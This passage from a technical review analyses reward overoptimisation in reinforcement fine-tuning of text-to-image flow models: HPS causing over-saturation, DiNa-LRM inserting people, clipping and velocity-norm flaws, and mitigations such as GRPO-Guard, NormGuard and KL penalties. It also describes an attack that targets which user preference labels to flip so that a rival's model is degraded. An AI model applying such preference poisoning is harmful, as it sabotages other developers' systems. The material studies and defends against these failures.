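| Detector | Detector score | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |
| Fine-tuned judge | The judge's own score | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |
| HPS and detector | Both rewards, more moderately | No clear pattern |

DeQA measures image quality, and VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. If the images had improved overall, at least one of these three scores should probably have risen.

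The images failed in ways that matched the rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, but these became over-saturated and unrealistic, and objects became less accurate. Training on the detector or the fine-tuned judge produced simple scenes with the object in the centre, and the images became less varied and less realistic. This makes sense for a detector, since an isolated object on a plain background is easy to detect. Training on HPS and the detector together still produced over-saturated colours.

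Malformed objects and bodies appeared under all four rewards. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, limbs and outlines were duplicated, and one image merged a human body with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably penalised such errors, so Hong and colleagues built a separate reward, ArtifactReward, to penalise them.

Their benchmark results are less bleak than the training curves. On WISE, a test of world knowledge in image generation, GPT-4o judged whether the images of the trained models were consistent with their prompts, realistic and attractive. For the version of Janus-Pro with 1 billion parameters, all four rewards raised all three scores. HPS training, for example, raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. The version with 7 billion parameters had more mixed results:

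| Training reward (7 billion parameters) | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

HPS training made the larger model's images more attractive but less realistic and less consistent with the prompt, which is the pattern a hackable proxy produces. The smaller model probably avoided these losses because its realism score started much lower, at 0.36 compared with 0.55. Gao and colleagues likewise found that weaker generators gained more from the same reward model. Visible flaws in some images therefore don't establish that a model is worse overall than before training.

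### Inserted people, animation and motionless videos

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stranger failure in a flow model. The team built a reward model, DiNa-LRM, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. DiNa-LRM scores an image's compressed code directly, without decoding it into pixels. The team then used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO-Fast, and tracked PickScore without training on it.

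At first, PickScore and the training reward rose together. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, while the training reward levelled off or fluctuated. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any, because DiNa-LRM tended to give higher scores to images with people in them. The generator also drifted towards anime and illustration unless the prompt asked for a photograph.

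Neither fault would be obvious in a single image, because an extra figure on a hillside can look natural and an illustration can be well drawn. The pattern becomes clear only across many prompts, or in a comparison of images from before and after training. The reward model also tended to score an attractive image that missed part of the prompt higher than a plainer one that followed it exactly, as Kirstain and colleagues had noticed with PickScore.

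The length of training mattered. In a separate 150-step run that used the reward's gradient, PickScore rose along with the training reward, and there was no obvious sign of overoptimisation. A developer who tested DiNa-LRM only in short runs might have concluded that it was safe.

Wang and colleagues' survey lists many other failures:

- Low-level damage includes artificial textures and fine grid patterns across the image.
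- Rewards for correct text can lead to gigantic lettering that covers the scene.
- In 3D generation, an object may have several front faces, because the reward judges flat views one at a time.
- In video, frames may become blurry, or nothing in the clip may move.

A motionless clip could earn a high score if the reward mainly measures how good individual frames look, because movement tends to cause blur and distortion. The survey also describes asymmetrical faces and duplicated objects, citing *SoliReward*, a paper on reward models for video, among other sources. It draws on the same paper to explain that such failures can occur because a reward model trained on pairs learns which of two samples is better, but not whether either is acceptable, and so can learn to reward superficial features.

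### How can developers detect overoptimisation?

The training reward rises whether or not quality improves, so it can't be used to detect overoptimisation. Developers usually check for it with a held-out metric, a score not used in training. At regular intervals, they generate images for a fixed set of prompts and compute both scores. If the held-out score starts to fall while the training reward keeps rising, quality has probably peaked. The DiNa-LRM paper adopted this set-up from GRPO-Guard, a modified version of Flow-GRPO.

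A held-out metric is useful only if its errors differ from those of the training reward. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, the aesthetic score was not part of the reward, yet it rose along with HPS while composition and prompt matching got worse. Both scores are built on CLIP and favour visually appealing images, so over-saturated images could raise both. A developer who tracked only the aesthetic score would have had apparent evidence that the images were improving.

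In the lighthouse example, suppose a second judge also overrates garish images, but less badly, scoring them 1.2 instead of 1.5. Its average score would rise from 0.25 to 1.19 over 15 rounds, while the gold reward fell to 0.05. Adding more judges with the same bias would not help. PickScore was a better check on DiNa-LRM because it has a different architecture and learned from different people's choices.

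A drop in a held-out metric is a problem only if the metric measures something the developer wants to keep. For example, training on a detector's score can make images plainer, which lowers their aesthetic score, but that may not matter to a developer who needs accurate diagrams.

Using the metric to choose when to stop training also optimises for it somewhat. Picking the best of 20 saved models is far weaker optimisation than thousands of training steps, so the metric should remain mostly reliable. The chosen model still needs a separate test, since the highest of 20 noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate.

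A diversity score such as Fan and colleagues' can reveal a loss of variety across seeds that quality scores don't detect. In Flow-GRPO's PickScore run without a KL penalty, for example, DeQA did not detect this loss. But variety can also fall with a perfect reward, so the loss is not evidence of overoptimisation. An overoptimised model can also have a good diversity score, for example if it makes a hundred different lighthouses that are all garish.

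Human raters come closest to measuring the gold reward. They can compare images from the trained model and the original one side by side without knowing which is which. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large change but not a small one. The raters should also see images from earlier stages of training, because a model can get worse during training and still beat the original. In the lighthouse example, the model after ten rounds still beats the original on average (0.40 against 0.25), although it is half as good as it was after five.

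Human raters can also make the same mistakes as the reward model, which learned from human choices. Someone who looks at two pictures for a few seconds may choose the more colourful one and miss a sixth finger on someone's hand. Raters need enough time and specific questions, such as whether the image contains anything the prompt did not request.

The developer could use the covariance formula to get an earlier warning, by asking people to rate a sample of the model's current images and calculating how well those ratings correlate with the training reward among images for the same prompt. Under exponential weighting, average quality peaks when the covariance reaches zero, so a steady decline would give warning before quality falls. Tang and colleagues saw such a decline in their language models.

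### Deliberately corrupted choices

The reward errors described so far are accidental, but when a model learns from its users' choices, someone could also corrupt those choices on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad images on a rival's service so that the rival's next model learns the wrong preferences.

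They extend Ferbach and colleagues' model of users who pick their favourite among several images. A fraction $\phi$ of the choices now comes from hostile users, who follow a different reward $h$, while honest users follow the gold reward $g$. With unlimited candidates, their Lemma 3.1 implies that one round changes the average of $e^g$ by

$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{g}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{g}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{g}, e^{h}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{h}]}$$

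where all the averages are over the current model's images. The first term is the improvement due to honest users and is never negative. The second depends on how the two rewards vary together. If hostile users happen to like many of the same images as honest ones, their choices also improve the model. If their tastes are opposed, their choices work against the honest ones. Wei and Zhang prove upper and lower bounds of the same form for any number of candidates.

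Suppose hostile users of the original three-style lighthouse model score each image $1 - g$, so they like sketches best. In the first round, honest users alone would raise the average of $e^g$ by 0.21, and hostile users alone would lower it by 0.145. The average therefore rises unless hostile users make more than 59% of the choices.

An attacker who chooses which preference labels to flip can lower the reward with far fewer flips than random errors would need. Wei and Zhang repeatedly retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, keeping 25,000 of its 50,000 generated images each time. Their simulated users preferred the classes in numerical order, with planes first and cars second. When no labels were flipped, the model made more and more planes, and the average reward rose. Wei and Zhang then flipped 20% of the preference labels used to select images. When they flipped labels at random, the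 reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, and results varied widely between runs. When an algorithm chose which labels to flip, the reward fell steadily, and the model mostly made images from the least popular classes, such as horses and ships. Targeted flips also lowered the reward on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Mixing in real photographs pulled the class shares back towards those in the real data, which helps guard against collapse. It didn't solve the problem, because it didn't pull the shares towards the classes that users preferred. Filtering out unusual choices risks removing the honest preferences of a minority.

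The attack would be hard to detect from the images alone because their quality did not noticeably decline during retraining. The horses and ships looked about as good as the planes would have, so a test for blur or distorted shapes would have found little wrong. A developer would need a separate set of preferences from trusted users to detect the attack.

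## Which features of the training algorithm make overoptimisation worse?

The training algorithm affects how quickly a model exploits the errors in its reward. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text. Reweighting the denoising steps, as TempFlow-GRPO does, made text accuracy rise much faster than under plain Flow-GRPO, but image quality also began to fall much earlier.

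A faster algorithm might reach the same level of overoptimisation sooner, so it is fairer to compare runs at equal proxy reward. If one run has lower quality in that comparison, its algorithm has made overoptimisation worse.

### Dividing by a tiny spread

Flow-GRPO divides each image's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. If four images score 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304, the mean is 0.3025 and the standard deviation is 0.0011, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four images that score 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34 get the same advantages, although the differences between their scores are ten times as large.

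For a single prompt, the division only changes the size of the update. But across prompts, it gives each one a similar influence, even those whose images get nearly identical scores from the reward model. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001 would account for about 80% of the score variance in the first group and less than 1% in the second.

Random errors mostly cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias does not. If a reward model gives dark images slightly higher scores, darkness can determine the advantages whenever the images are otherwise equally good. Dividing by the spread of rewards also prevents training from slowing down as the images for a prompt become more alike, because the divisor shrinks with the spread.

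In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this problem "illusory advantage". They trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on several rewards. HPS v2 led to over-saturated images, and UnifiedReward, another learned scorer, led to unnaturally dark ones.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that this helps because win rates are more spread out than scores. But if the second model ranks the four images above in the same order as their scores, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Pref-GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

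The wider spread therefore can't explain the benefit. Win rates do limit the influence of outliers. If the best image had scored 0.9 instead of 0.304, its ordinary advantage would have been 1.73, but its advantage based on win rate would still have been 1.34. The judge may also be more reliable when given two images together.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts for which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets specific requirements:

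| Training reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPS v2 | 58.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPS v2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| Win rates (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

The UniGenBench result is more convincing because PickScore and ImageReward also rose in the runs that produced over-saturated and dark images, so neither score reflected those faults. Pref-GRPO's images showed neither fault, which suggests that it delayed overoptimisation beyond the length of these runs. However, the comparison changed both the judge and the form of the reward, so it doesn't show which change helped. A biased judge would still favour dark images in every close comparison.

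### Giving small differences less weight

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, address the division directly. They remove it and raise the difference from the group's mean to a power above 1:

$$A_i = \mathrm{sign}(r_i - \bar r)\,|r_i - \bar r|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

They then divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which keeps updates a reasonable size without giving every prompt equal influence.

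Raising the advantage to a power comes from changing the penalty for moving the model. Suppose changing an image's probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta p$ gives a benefit of $A\,\delta p$, where $A$ is the plain difference from the mean. With the usual penalty of $(\delta p)^2/2p$, which approximates the KL divergence, the best change is $p\,A$. Sun and colleagues divide the penalty by $|A|^\gamma$, so that changes are penalised less for images with large advantages. The best change is then $p\,A\,|A|^\gamma$.

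The best image scores 0.0015 above the mean in one of the two groups described earlier and 0.015 above it in the other. Ordinary normalisation gives both images the same advantage. Without the division, the second image's advantage is 10 times the first's, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is 100 times the first's.

Squaring the advantage protects against small errors, but it can make large ones worse. In the earlier lighthouse example with garish images, the average reward starts at 0.25, a garish image scores 1.5 and a good oil painting scores 1. The garish image's advantage is therefore 1.7 times the oil painting's, and squaring raises this ratio to 2.8.

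Sun and colleagues compared their method with DanceGRPO, using a mixture of HPS v2.1 and CLIP as the reward. On FLUX.1-dev, their method raised both training scores more than DanceGRPO did, so its better results on other measures did not come from optimising the reward less.

| Test of FLUX.1-dev | Original | DanceGRPO | Super-linear shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
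| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.2 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

The method prevented the fall in the overall GenEval score, but counting still got worse. On long prompts, it avoided about three-quarters of DanceGRPO's loss. Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to training mostly on short prompts. On short prompts, the text-rendering score fell from 37.6 to 28.2 under both DanceGRPO and the new method.

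### Clipping that fails for good images

Clipping can limit a batch's effect on the model only if the probability ratios $\rho$ reach both $1+\delta$ for steps with a positive advantage and $1-\delta$ for steps with a negative one.

Let $m = \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{old}}$ be the change in a step's predicted mean since the model generated the image. If $z$ is the noise the sampler added at that step, then

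$$\log \rho = \frac{m \cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}} - \frac{\|m\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta}$$

The first term averages zero and the second is never positive, so the average of $\log\rho$ is $-\|m\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2\Delta)$. GRPO-Guard concludes that ratios tend to fall below 1. The ratios for steps that led to high-scoring images then rarely reach the upper limit, so training keeps reinforcing those steps. In the paper's Flow-GRPO runs, no ratios exceeded the upper limit, but many fell below the lower limit, all of them at the last step.

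The formula alone does not prove their explanation. The average of $\log\rho$ under the old model is minus the KL divergence between the two models' steps, whatever distributions they follow, so a negative value is not peculiar to flow models. The exact ratio itself still averages 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\rho] = \int p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,dx = 1$$

If $\lambda = \|m\|^2/(\sigma_t^2\Delta)$, then $\log\rho$ has mean $-\lambda/2$ and variance $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the median ratio is only 0.61, but some ratios are large enough to bring the average up to 1. About a quarter exceed 1.2, so capping the ratio at that value would still have an effect.

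Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Controlled GRPO*, identify what changes in practice. Flow-GRPO code usually averages the log-probability over the $D$ entries of the image's code instead of adding them up. This divides the mean of $\log\rho$ by $D$ and its variance by $D^2$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\rho_{\text{avg}}] = \exp\left(-\frac{\lambda}{2D} + \frac{\lambda}{2D^2}\right) < 1 \quad \text{for } D > 1$$

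Averaging biases the ratio below 1 because it removes the rare large values that keep the mean of the exact probability ratio at 1. In a small test model, the measured average log-ratio at the last step was −0.0027, as the formula predicted. The measured standard deviation was 0.0009, so the typical ratio was about three standard deviations below 1.

Adding up the entries would not solve the problem. The figures for the test model imply about 16,400 entries and a $\lambda$ of about 89. The median exact ratio would be $e^{-44}$, so nearly every step would fall far below the lower limit.

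### How much does GRPO-Guard help?

GRPO-Guard first removes the shift and then the dependence on the step's noise level:

$$\log\hat\rho = \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\left(\log\rho + \frac{\|m\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta}\right) = m \cdot z$$

The corrected values are centred on zero, and both limits take effect about equally often. GRPO-Guard also divides each step's loss by the step length $\Delta$. Together, these changes reduced the variation in gradient size between steps from about 20-fold to 2.5-fold.

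Wang and colleagues compared runs of equal length without a KL penalty. They scaled HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward so that the original model scored 1 on each, then used the average of the three as a stand-in for the gold reward.

| Base method and training reward | Proxy, base method | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, base method | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
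| Flow-GRPO, text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Flow-GRPO, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| DanceGRPO, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| DanceGRPO, text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The Flow-GRPO runs used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the DanceGRPO runs used FLUX.1-dev. Since the proxy scores are nearly equal, the table is good evidence that the algorithm affects quality. The benefit of GRPO-Guard varied widely. In the Flow-GRPO runs, it prevented nearly all of the loss in quality on text rendering but only about a third on GenEval.

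In the ordinary runs, proxy scores rose quickly while gold scores fell sharply. With GRPO-Guard, the proxy score rose at a similar rate and the gold score held up much better. In text-rendering tests of GRPO-Guard's parts, correcting the mean prevented much of the decline in gold score, and equalising the spread helped further but slightly slowed the proxy's rise. GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate than Flow-GRPO, which may account for some of the difference.

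The PickScore runs show a weakness of this gold score, which rose by 16% under ordinary Flow-GRPO even though faces became nearly identical across seeds and bodies were badly proportioned.

In a test reported in the supplement to *GRPO-Guard* (CVPR 2026), human raters compared 100 pairs of images on both the GenEval and text-rendering tasks, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard to the ordinary methods for image quality and overall quality. With 100 pairs, the standard error of a win rate is up to five percentage points, so the test could detect only fairly large differences. The raters didn't compare GRPO-Guard with the original model, so their preference doesn't show that quality had stopped falling.

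The supplement also compares GRPO-Guard to a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 0.04$ on text rendering. Adding the penalty to Flow-GRPO slowed learning substantially. GRPO-Guard learned faster and reached a higher gold score, and it still did better than Flow-GRPO when both used the penalty. The comparison covers only one value of $\beta$, so a weaker penalty might have done better.

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Flow-DPPO* that GRPO-Guard treats a symptom. Each ratio depends on one random draw of noise, so even a centred ratio is a poor measure of how far the model has moved. The exact KL divergence of a step is $\|m\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2\Delta)$, which takes almost no compute. Flow-DPPO blocks an update only if this divergence is already above a threshold and the update would move the model further away. On FLUX.1-dev, it produced images with less visible damage than Flow-GRPO or GRPO-Guard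 did, and its accuracy on complex prompts was competitive.

If the reward is flawed, even ideal clipping would only delay overoptimisation, because it limits how much the model changes with each batch, not how much it changes in total. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO-Guard cannot eliminate failures caused by the reward model.

### Velocities that grow too long

Methods without probability ratios can also damage images. *NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of the velocity vector, $\|v_\theta\|$, after training with DiffusionNFT, Advantage Weighted Matching and DPO. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, the vector was 5% to 15% longer than in the original model at every stage of generation.

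Suppose every velocity becomes longer by a fraction $s$ but keeps its direction. The total movement from noise to image grows by the same fraction, so the sampler overshoots and ends at

$$x_0' = (1+s)\,x_0 - s\,\varepsilon$$

If image and noise are uncorrelated, increasing the velocity by a small fraction $s$ multiplies the average squared size of the image's code by about $1+2s$, so a 10% increase in velocity adds roughly 20%. After decoding, the excess appears as harsh contrast, over-sharpened edges and unnatural colours. In two of the trained models, the variance of brightness within an image was 24% and 46% higher than in the original. The 46% increase is more than this simple calculation predicts even for a 15% increase in velocity, so the decoder or other changes in the model probably contribute.

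Shortening the velocities after training did not help. The rewards stayed the same or fell slightly, and the images still had sharpening and lighting faults. The rest of the network had apparently adapted to the longer velocities.

Pan and colleagues also calculated how the reward would respond to a small uniform change in length. Across 6,400 samples the effect was close to zero on average, although it varied greatly between samples. This suggests that the extra length adds little to the reward, so training can suppress it at little cost. NormGuard adds a penalty proportional to

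$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\|v_\theta\|^2 - \|v_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{\|v_{\text{ref}}\|^2}\right)$$

where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's velocity. A velocity that is 10% too long has a penalty of 0.21, while one that is shorter than the original has none. Changes of direction are free as long as the length does not grow.

Two multimodal language models, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1, compared images from training with and without the NormGuard penalty, and both preferred the NormGuard images in all seven combinations of generator, training method and reward. GPT-4.1's widest margin was 73% to 23%, and its narrowest was 51% to 46%. The penalty barely changed the training reward. A detector of AI-generated images also rated the NormGuard images as more realistic in six of the seven combinations.

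Stopping the ordinary run earlier did not produce the same benefit as NormGuard. With DiffusionNFT on FLUX.2-klein, another flow model, the ordinary run's realism score fell from 0.259 to 0.240 between rounds 160 and 200, while its PickScore rose from 0.898 to 0.905. At round 200, the NormGuard run had a realism score of 0.274 and a PickScore of 0.910. NormGuard therefore delayed this decline in realism by more than 40 rounds. It reduced the excess brightness variance but did not remove it. Pan and colleagues do not know why velocities grow, and they did not study Flow-GRPO, whose gradient has a different form.

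### Sharp peaks in the reward

A method that differentiates through the reward model can find tiny changes to an image that raise its score a lot. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare these with adversarial examples, images with barely visible changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They define the sharpness of a reward as how much the score can fall within a small distance $h$ of an image:

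$$\text{sharpness} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x) - \min_{\|e\| < h} r(x+e)\right]$$

An image with a reward score of 0.9 is suspicious if a slight disturbance lowers the score to 0.3. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2 with DRaFT and measured this sensitivity, called sharpness, as training progressed. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations don't prove that sharpness lowers quality, because anything that rises during training will correlate negatively with a score that falls.

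A stronger test is to change the training, as RSA-FT does. It optimises the lowest score near each image instead of the image's own score. It estimates that lowest score by taking one small step from the image against the reward's gradient. It does the same for the generator's weights, so the score has to stay high under small changes to both the image and the weights. The reward model needs no retraining.

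| Model and training method | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.12 |
| ReFL | 31.22 | 22.37 | 1.15 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 31.43 | 22.41 | 1.17 |

AlignProp resembles DRaFT but varies how many sampling steps it differentiates through. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore fell without RSA-FT but clearly rose with it. On Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model, RSA-FT only brought PickScore back to its original level. A study with 17 human raters supported RSA-FT, although Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive.

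They left policy-gradient training to future work. Flow-GRPO may already have some of this protection, because it estimates the effect of a change by averaging over random noise, which blurs very narrow peaks in the reward. Neither kind of smoothing can remove a broad error. If a reward model overrates any landscape with a person in it, as DiNa-LRM tended to, it will also overrate slightly altered versions of that landscape.

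## Does a penalty for leaving the original model prevent drift?

Without a penalty, the reward-weighted loop keeps changing the model until nearly all of its images score close to the maximum. The usual remedy is a loss term that grows as the model departs from the pre-trained one. Fan and colleagues added such a term to ORW-CFM and called the result ORW-CFM-W2, after the Wasserstein-2 distance. Flow-GRPO uses a KL penalty. The two penalties are nearly the same despite their different names, and both reduce drift but don't stop it.

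### From velocities to images

Nobody can compute the exact Wasserstein-2 distance between two large image models, so Fan and colleagues derived an upper bound from the difference between the models' velocities, which is easy to measure.

Suppose the original and fine-tuned models start from the same noise. Their half-finished images move apart for two reasons. The models have different velocities at the same point, which opens a gap. Once there is a gap, the images are at different points, where even the original model's velocity differs, so the gap can widen further. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $v_{\text{ref}}$, the fastest rate at which it changes with position. The final gap $f$ then satisfies

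$$f \le \int_0^1 e^{Lt}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|\,dt$$

A difference that arises at time $t$ has time $t$ left in which to grow, hence the factor $e^{Lt}$, which is never more than $e^L$. Squaring both sides and averaging over all starting noises bounds the average squared gap. The Wasserstein-2 distance uses the best possible pairing of images, so pairing them by shared noise can only give a larger value. The result is Theorem 3 in the paper:

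$$W_2^2(p_\theta, p_{\text{ref}}) \le e^{2L}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2\,dt$$

The average is over points that the fine-tuned model passes through as it generates images.

The proof is sound, but the factor $e^{2L}$, which is 7.4 for $L = 1$ and about 485 million for $L = 10$, can make the bound very loose. In the earlier example where images are single numbers and $-1$ and $+1$ are equally common, the slope of the velocity at $x_t = 0$ is $-2$ at $t = 0.5$ and $-890$ at $t = 0.1$. A tiny push there determines which of the two images the sampler produces. The slope steepens without limit as $t$ approaches 0. Few samples pass through that point so late, but $L$ depends on the worst case, so it is infinite and the bound gives no information.

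The training loss leaves the factor out and puts an adjustable weight $\alpha$ in its place:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w(x_0)\,\|v_\theta - u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2\,\right]$$

As before, $u = \varepsilon - x_0$ is the target velocity. The extra term requires only one more pass through the frozen original network. But no value of $\alpha$ guarantees a particular Wasserstein-2 distance. The loss also measures the velocity difference at finished images with fresh noise added, while the theorem uses points on the sampler's own path. The two sets of points have the same distribution only if the sampler's velocity is the one implied by its finished images, and fine-tuning does not ensure this.

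*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness. The penalty applies to any change in velocity, even one that leaves the finished images unchanged, such as the earlier example of rotating a perfectly round cloud.

### Where the penalised model comes to rest

We can find the velocity that minimises the penalised loss exactly. At a fixed point $x_t$, setting the derivative to zero gives

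$$v^*(x_t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,u \mid x_t] + \alpha\,v_{\text{ref}}}{\mathbb{E}[w \mid x_t] + \alpha}$$

The minimiser is a weighted average of the original velocity and the reward-weighted velocity from Theorem 1. The original velocity's share is $\alpha/(\bar w + \alpha)$, where $\bar w = \mathbb{E}[w \mid x_t]$. In the example with $-1$ and $+1$, suppose $+1$ has weight 3 and $-1$ has weight 1. At $t = 0.5$ and $x_t = 0$, the original velocity is 0, the reward-weighted velocity is $-1$ and $\bar w$ is 2. With $\alpha = 2$, the minimiser is $-0.5$, halfway between the two velocities.

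The next round starts from the new model's images, so the target moves again. If the model's velocity equals the average of $u$ over its own samples, training comes to rest when

$$\alpha\,(v - v_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\,u \mid x_t)$$

The left-hand side is the pull back towards the original model, and the right-hand side is the same push towards higher reward as in the analysis of small steps.

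This equation shows why the penalty prevents total collapse. If the model made only one image for a prompt, the covariance would be zero, because there would be no better or worse images to compare. The velocity would still differ from $v_{\text{ref}}$, so the penalty's pull toward $v_{\text{ref}}$ would be unopposed and would restore some variety. The penalty can't prevent all drift, because wherever reward and velocity vary together, the model must move away from $v_{\text{ref}}$ before the penalty's pull balances the push from the reward.

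The penalty's relative strength depends on the scale of the weights. Adding a positive constant to every reward makes every $w$ larger and the penalty relatively weaker, whereas the same change would not affect the ideal result if there were no penalty. Fan and colleagues used raw CLIP scores with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ on Stable Diffusion 3. An image with a score of 28.7 has a weight of about 18, so the original velocity's share is around 5%. At a score of 35.5, the weight is about 35 and the share is below 3%, so the penalty weakens as training raises scores.

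In an extreme case, the penalty could fail to stop drift. Suppose each image is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean that starts at 0, and the reward equals that number. A rough calculation for $\tau = 0.1$ suggests that a penalty with $\alpha = 0.05$ would hold the mean at about 2.6. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the mean would rise forever because the weights would grow faster than the penalty's pull toward the original model. Real image rewards usually have a ceiling, which would stop the rise. Dividing the weights by their average would also keep the balance between the reward and the penalty steady.

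### Theorems 4 and 5

Fan and colleagues describe the effect of the penalty differently, with a formula for the distribution of finished images. Let $D_n(x)$ be the average of $\|v_n - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ over noisy versions of image $x$, where $v_n$ is the velocity after $n$ rounds. Theorem 4 states that

$$p_n(x) \propto w(x)\,p_{n-1}(x)\,\exp\big(-\zeta\alpha\,D_{n-1}(x)\big)$$

where $\zeta$ is an unspecified positive constant. Each round multiplies an image's probability by its reward weight, then reduces it if the model's velocity near that image has already moved far. Applying this $N$ times with exponential weights gives Theorem 5:

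$$p_N(x) \propto q(x)\,\exp\Big(N\tau\,r(x) - \zeta\alpha\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{n-1}(x)\Big)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is Theorem 2.

The first round shows that these formulas are not exact. Training starts from the original model, so $D_0(x) = 0$ for every image, and Theorem 4 gives $p_1 \propto w\,q$ for any $\alpha$. But the exact minimiser approaches $v_{\text{ref}}$ as $\alpha$ grows, so a very strong penalty should leave the model almost unchanged. In the two-image example, Theorem 4 gives $+1$ a 75% share of the output after one round with any penalty. With $\alpha = 2$, the velocity at every point lies between the original and the reward-weighted one, so the true share is between 50% and 75%.

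The weak step in the proof is a general rule that training multiplies each image's probability by the exponential of minus its loss, times a constant. Fan and colleagues support this rule by analogy with reinforcement learning, energy-based models and Bayesian inference, but it does not follow from the flow-matching loss. Taken literally, it would make heavily weighted images rarer, because the weight increases their loss. Fan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the fitting error is negligible and putting the factor $w(x)$ in front. But even a perfect network has some fitting error, because it has to predict one average for many different target velocities.

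Theorem 5 also doesn't explain why the penalty prevents collapse. If $D_n(x)$ settled at a fixed value for each image, the exponent would keep growing with $N$, and the model would converge on the image with the best balance of reward and penalty, unless that balance were exactly equal for all the remaining images. The resting condition above gives a better explanation.

### Flow-GRPO's KL penalty is a close relative

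Each step of Flow-GRPO's random sampler is a draw from a normal distribution. Lee and colleagues note that the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same fixed spread depends only on the squared difference of their means. Changing the velocity from $v_{\text{ref}}$ to $v_\theta$ changes the mean of a Flow-GRPO step directly, and also through the estimate of the noise that the sampler removes. Together, these effects shift the mean by $\Delta\,\big(1 + \sigma_t^2(1-t)/(2t)\big)$ times the difference in velocity. Dividing the square of that shift by twice the step's variance, $\sigma_t^2\Delta$, gives the formula in Liu and colleagues' paper:

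$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

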